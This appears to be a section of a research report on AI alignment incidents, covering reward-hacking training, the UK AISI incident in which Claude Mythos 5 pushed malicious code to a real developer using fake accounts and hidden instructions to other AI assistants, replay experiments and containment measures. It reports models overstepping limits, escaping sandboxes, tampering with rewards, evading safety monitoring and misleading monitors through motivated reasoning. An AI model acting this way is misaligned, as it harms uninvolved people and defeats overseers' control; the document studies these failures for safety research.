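Anthropic has since given a different model further training that rewarded cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments (training tasks with their scoring rules) that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. Researchers then tested the model in simulations where another language model made up the result of every action. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function,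 and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic has released misbehaved to the same degree.

This is strong evidence that further training can produce an agent willing to do serious harm for a high score. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because Anthropic chose these environments for their flaws. When the company reviewed its production environments in April 2026, it flagged just over a tenth of them for problems including broken tasks and reward hacking. Anthropic also found evidence that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour substantially reduces reward hacking.

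Some trained behaviour may last longer than its developers want. Companies train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, and Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that this can pass on an older model's attitudes without anyone deciding to keep them. According to the essay, narrow, noticeable behaviours will probably be fairly easy to reverse with contrary examples, and broad attitudes will be harder. If so, a general concern for other people's data might last longer than a specific reluctance to delete records. But this is a prediction, and the experiment with trading voyages, where conflicting examples made up only 2% of the data, suggests that even a broad principle can quickly stop guiding behaviour.

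### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Developers can also make a model safer by never teaching it certain things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. When they then trained the models on the missing kind of text, the models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times better than safeguards added after pretraining, and the filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

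The ten-example experiment and this one measured different things. Fine-tuning on a few examples can change what a model will do with knowledge it already has, but teaching it a subject from scratch takes far more data.

Filtering therefore removes knowledge without adding restraint. A filtered model asked how to make a biological weapon may still try to help but get the details wrong. If someone puts the missing information in the prompt, the model can use it. Filtering also suits only knowledge that most users don't need. A useful database agent has to know how to delete a record, and a useful office assistant has to know something about persuading people.

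### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well models could break into computer systems, using capture-the-flag challenges in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their filters. Across 122 attempts at two challenges, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2026).

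In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the real target might install. The model submitted malicious code to a project run by a developer who had nothing to do with the test, and created several fake accounts to pressure the developer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack failed, and the institute knows of no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

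Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up the challenges incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. The institute said it had not been clear that "such instructions were necessary when using models with alignment training". The testers had in effect relied on a learned constraint, because with the filters off there was little else to stop the models.

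### Replaying the decision

Mythos 5 had described the developer as a "persona", so it might have attacked because it honestly believed that the developer was part of the exercise. In that case the problem would be a factual mistake, and the constraint against harming real people might be intact. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at the institute by replaying the decision:

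1. They stopped the recorded run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and compacted everything so far into a summary.
2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model invented the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.
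5. Separately, they asked the model about the same situation, for example whether continuing would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was outside the scope of the test. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in all 25 replays. This count includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. If the true rate were below about 89%, the chance of 25 out of 25 would be less than 5%.

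The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. With this instruction on top of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 replays. The instruction therefore prevented most attacks, which the facts alone had failed to do. GPT-6 Astra's restraint had also depended on instructions. In the institute's earlier tests, an instruction ruling out internet use almost eliminated its attacks on outsiders. Neither result looks like a firm learned constraint, because a model with such a constraint should not need to be told not to attack. Three attacks in 25 is also a high rate under an explicit prohibition, although the researchers note that such an instruction would normally appear in the prompt and not in a summary.

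Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. When the researchers asked whether the developer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, they found a clear gap between answers and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Models that did stop typically did not undo what they had already done to the developer before the summary.

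### Excuses that favour the task

The models often did not consider harm. Depending on the model, they reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked directly whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments that the developer was simulated.

In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 inferred from a project file of instructions for Claude that an AI must be running the project, but many human developers use Claude and keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that the developer had to be part of the exercise because no genuine exercise would authorise an attack on an outsider. This assumes that somebody had authorised the attack. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although Mythos 5 was released in June 2026.

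The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which a model's conclusions depend partly on what would let it finish its task. This one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer was real and arguments that the developer was real were therefore much more likely to be valid. A fairer test would include cases where the target is simulated and believing it to be real would help with the task. Their stronger argument is that Mythos 5 reasoned worse on this question than less capable Claude models, so a general lack of ability cannot explain its errors. Mythos 5 also claimed more often that the developer was simulated as it got further into the task, and the evidence did not justify the increase.

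A model's poor justifications can also mislead a filter. Anthropic concluded that, in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model's reasoning made the actions seem legitimate. A monitor that checked which outside systems the agent had contacted would be harder to mislead this way.

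### Newer models and suspected tests

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges to test whether the July attack was a fluke. Each challenge included a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in a model's output when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
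|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but only Opus 5.5 mainly cited the rules or the harm. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be difficult to carry out, so a more capable model that weighed the decision the same way might attempt one. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when its long reasoning used up the available space.

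The results also show how much a test's setting matters. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In these challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, though the shortened runs account for some of the difference.

Later Claude models clearly attacked less, but they also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, and identified it 45% of the time when the researchers asked about the exercise's purpose. The newer models did both considerably more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better restraint and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree on this question, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos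 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Astra's behavior is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly said that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave better on a real network. But its instructions put the outsiders off limits whether or not they were real, and it attacked them in about a third of runs. Models have also mistaken real people for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did with a developer, so a model's statement that nobody can be hurt is a poor reason to disregard what it does next.

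### Anthropic's view of the causes

Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests built by an outside partner, after a configuration error left the tests connected to the internet. In its preliminary assessment in August, Anthropic identified two failures in the models. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted evidence of a real connection in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions on the real internet to solve a test.

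Anthropic also blames the tests. Testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to doubt that the systems it reached were real. In one case, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website. The company now asks testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, and to check beforehand that each challenge can be solved.

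It attributes the failures mainly to training environments that reward cheating or that a model cannot solve honestly. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. For example, the model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one, and added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to the environments for about a month, but later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

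The experiment with 80 flawed environments makes this explanation plausible, because it produced similar but worse behaviour. It does not show that the far fewer flaws in ordinary training caused the July incidents, and Anthropic presents the link as a hypothesis and only a partial cause. Järviniemi and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, reached a similar view. They suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion helps complete the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

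### Containment after the incidents

Järviniemi and colleagues point to similar incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. A sandbox is an external control, but it works only as long as the agent cannot find a flaw in the software that enforces it.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved its high-risk security tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it can run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also built a version for reinforcement learning, modified so that training would not encourage the model to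 evade the classifier.

The company asks outside testers to take similar precautions. Before an evaluation, they should have the model try to break out of its sandbox under close human supervision, and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. During the evaluation, a monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise should check the model's reasoning, actions and network activity.

These measures would limit the damage from an agent that ignores a constraint, whatever the reason. But they would not reveal the reason, which a developer would need to know to correct the model itself.

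### Three explanations for a broken constraint

Suppose the database agent deletes the old records, even though it says when asked that deleting them would be wrong. It may never have learned a constraint against deletion. Its answer is weak evidence that it did, because a model can learn to state moral judgments from pretraining without any tendency to act on them.

The model may instead have learned the constraint only for some settings. Its training might have covered short conversations about deletion but not long migrations using software tools. Anthropic came to this conclusion about its Claude 4 models.

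Or the agent may have a constraint that applies during migrations, but set it aside when following it would delay the task too much. It would keep the records if repairing them took ten minutes, but delete them if repair took a week. Under this report's definition, this is a preference, not a constraint, but it calls for different training than a missing constraint does.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the setting and the gain separately:

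| Explanation | New setting, equally large gain | Same setting, very small gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Violates | Violates |
| Learned only for some settings | Holds back if the setting resembles its safety training | Violates |
| Outweighed by the task | Violates | Holds back |

The published replays of the July attack changed what Mythos 5 knew but kept the setting and the gain the same, so they do not make this comparison. The direct questions changed the setting and the gain at once, because answering a question is a short conversation in which the model has nothing to gain. The gap between Mythos 5's judgement and its actions therefore makes an honest mistake unlikely, but it is compatible with all three rows of the table.

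*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from internal testing and training, found only four incidents of comparable severity, all in security tests from the same partner. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) found no confirmed sabotage when four leading models worked as coding assistants on safety research. These results could mean that the models' restraint covers ordinary work but not security challenges. But security challenges also reward persistence more than most work does, and an unsolvable one leaves an agent with no permitted way to succeed, so the same pattern would appear if the task had outweighed the constraint.

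A cleaner experiment would give Mythos 5 the same kind of challenge, but with a permitted solution that takes slightly longer than the attack. If the model nearly always chose the permitted solution, and attacked more often as that solution became slower, it would have some real restraint that the original task had outweighed. If it attacked even when the permitted solution was only slightly slower, it would have no effective constraint in that setting. Researchers could then check for a constraint in other settings by offering an equally large gain in, for example, an accounting task.

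Examining the model's internal activity could also help. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that behavioural tests are not reliable when a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They also warn that a model may represent an action as harmful without using that information to decide what to do. Researchers can check by suppressing the internal activity that represents harm and running the task again. If Mythos 5's attack rate in the simulated challenges then rose above 60%, that activity had been restraining it to some degree. If the rate stayed the same, the model was probably not using the information about harm to decide.

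A model that suspects it is being tested may hold back in every condition, which complicates all of these comparisons. OpenAI and Apollo Research have edited remarks about testing out of a model's written reasoning. Doing the same with Opus 5.5, which has not yet attacked anyone in these experiments, would be a natural first step.
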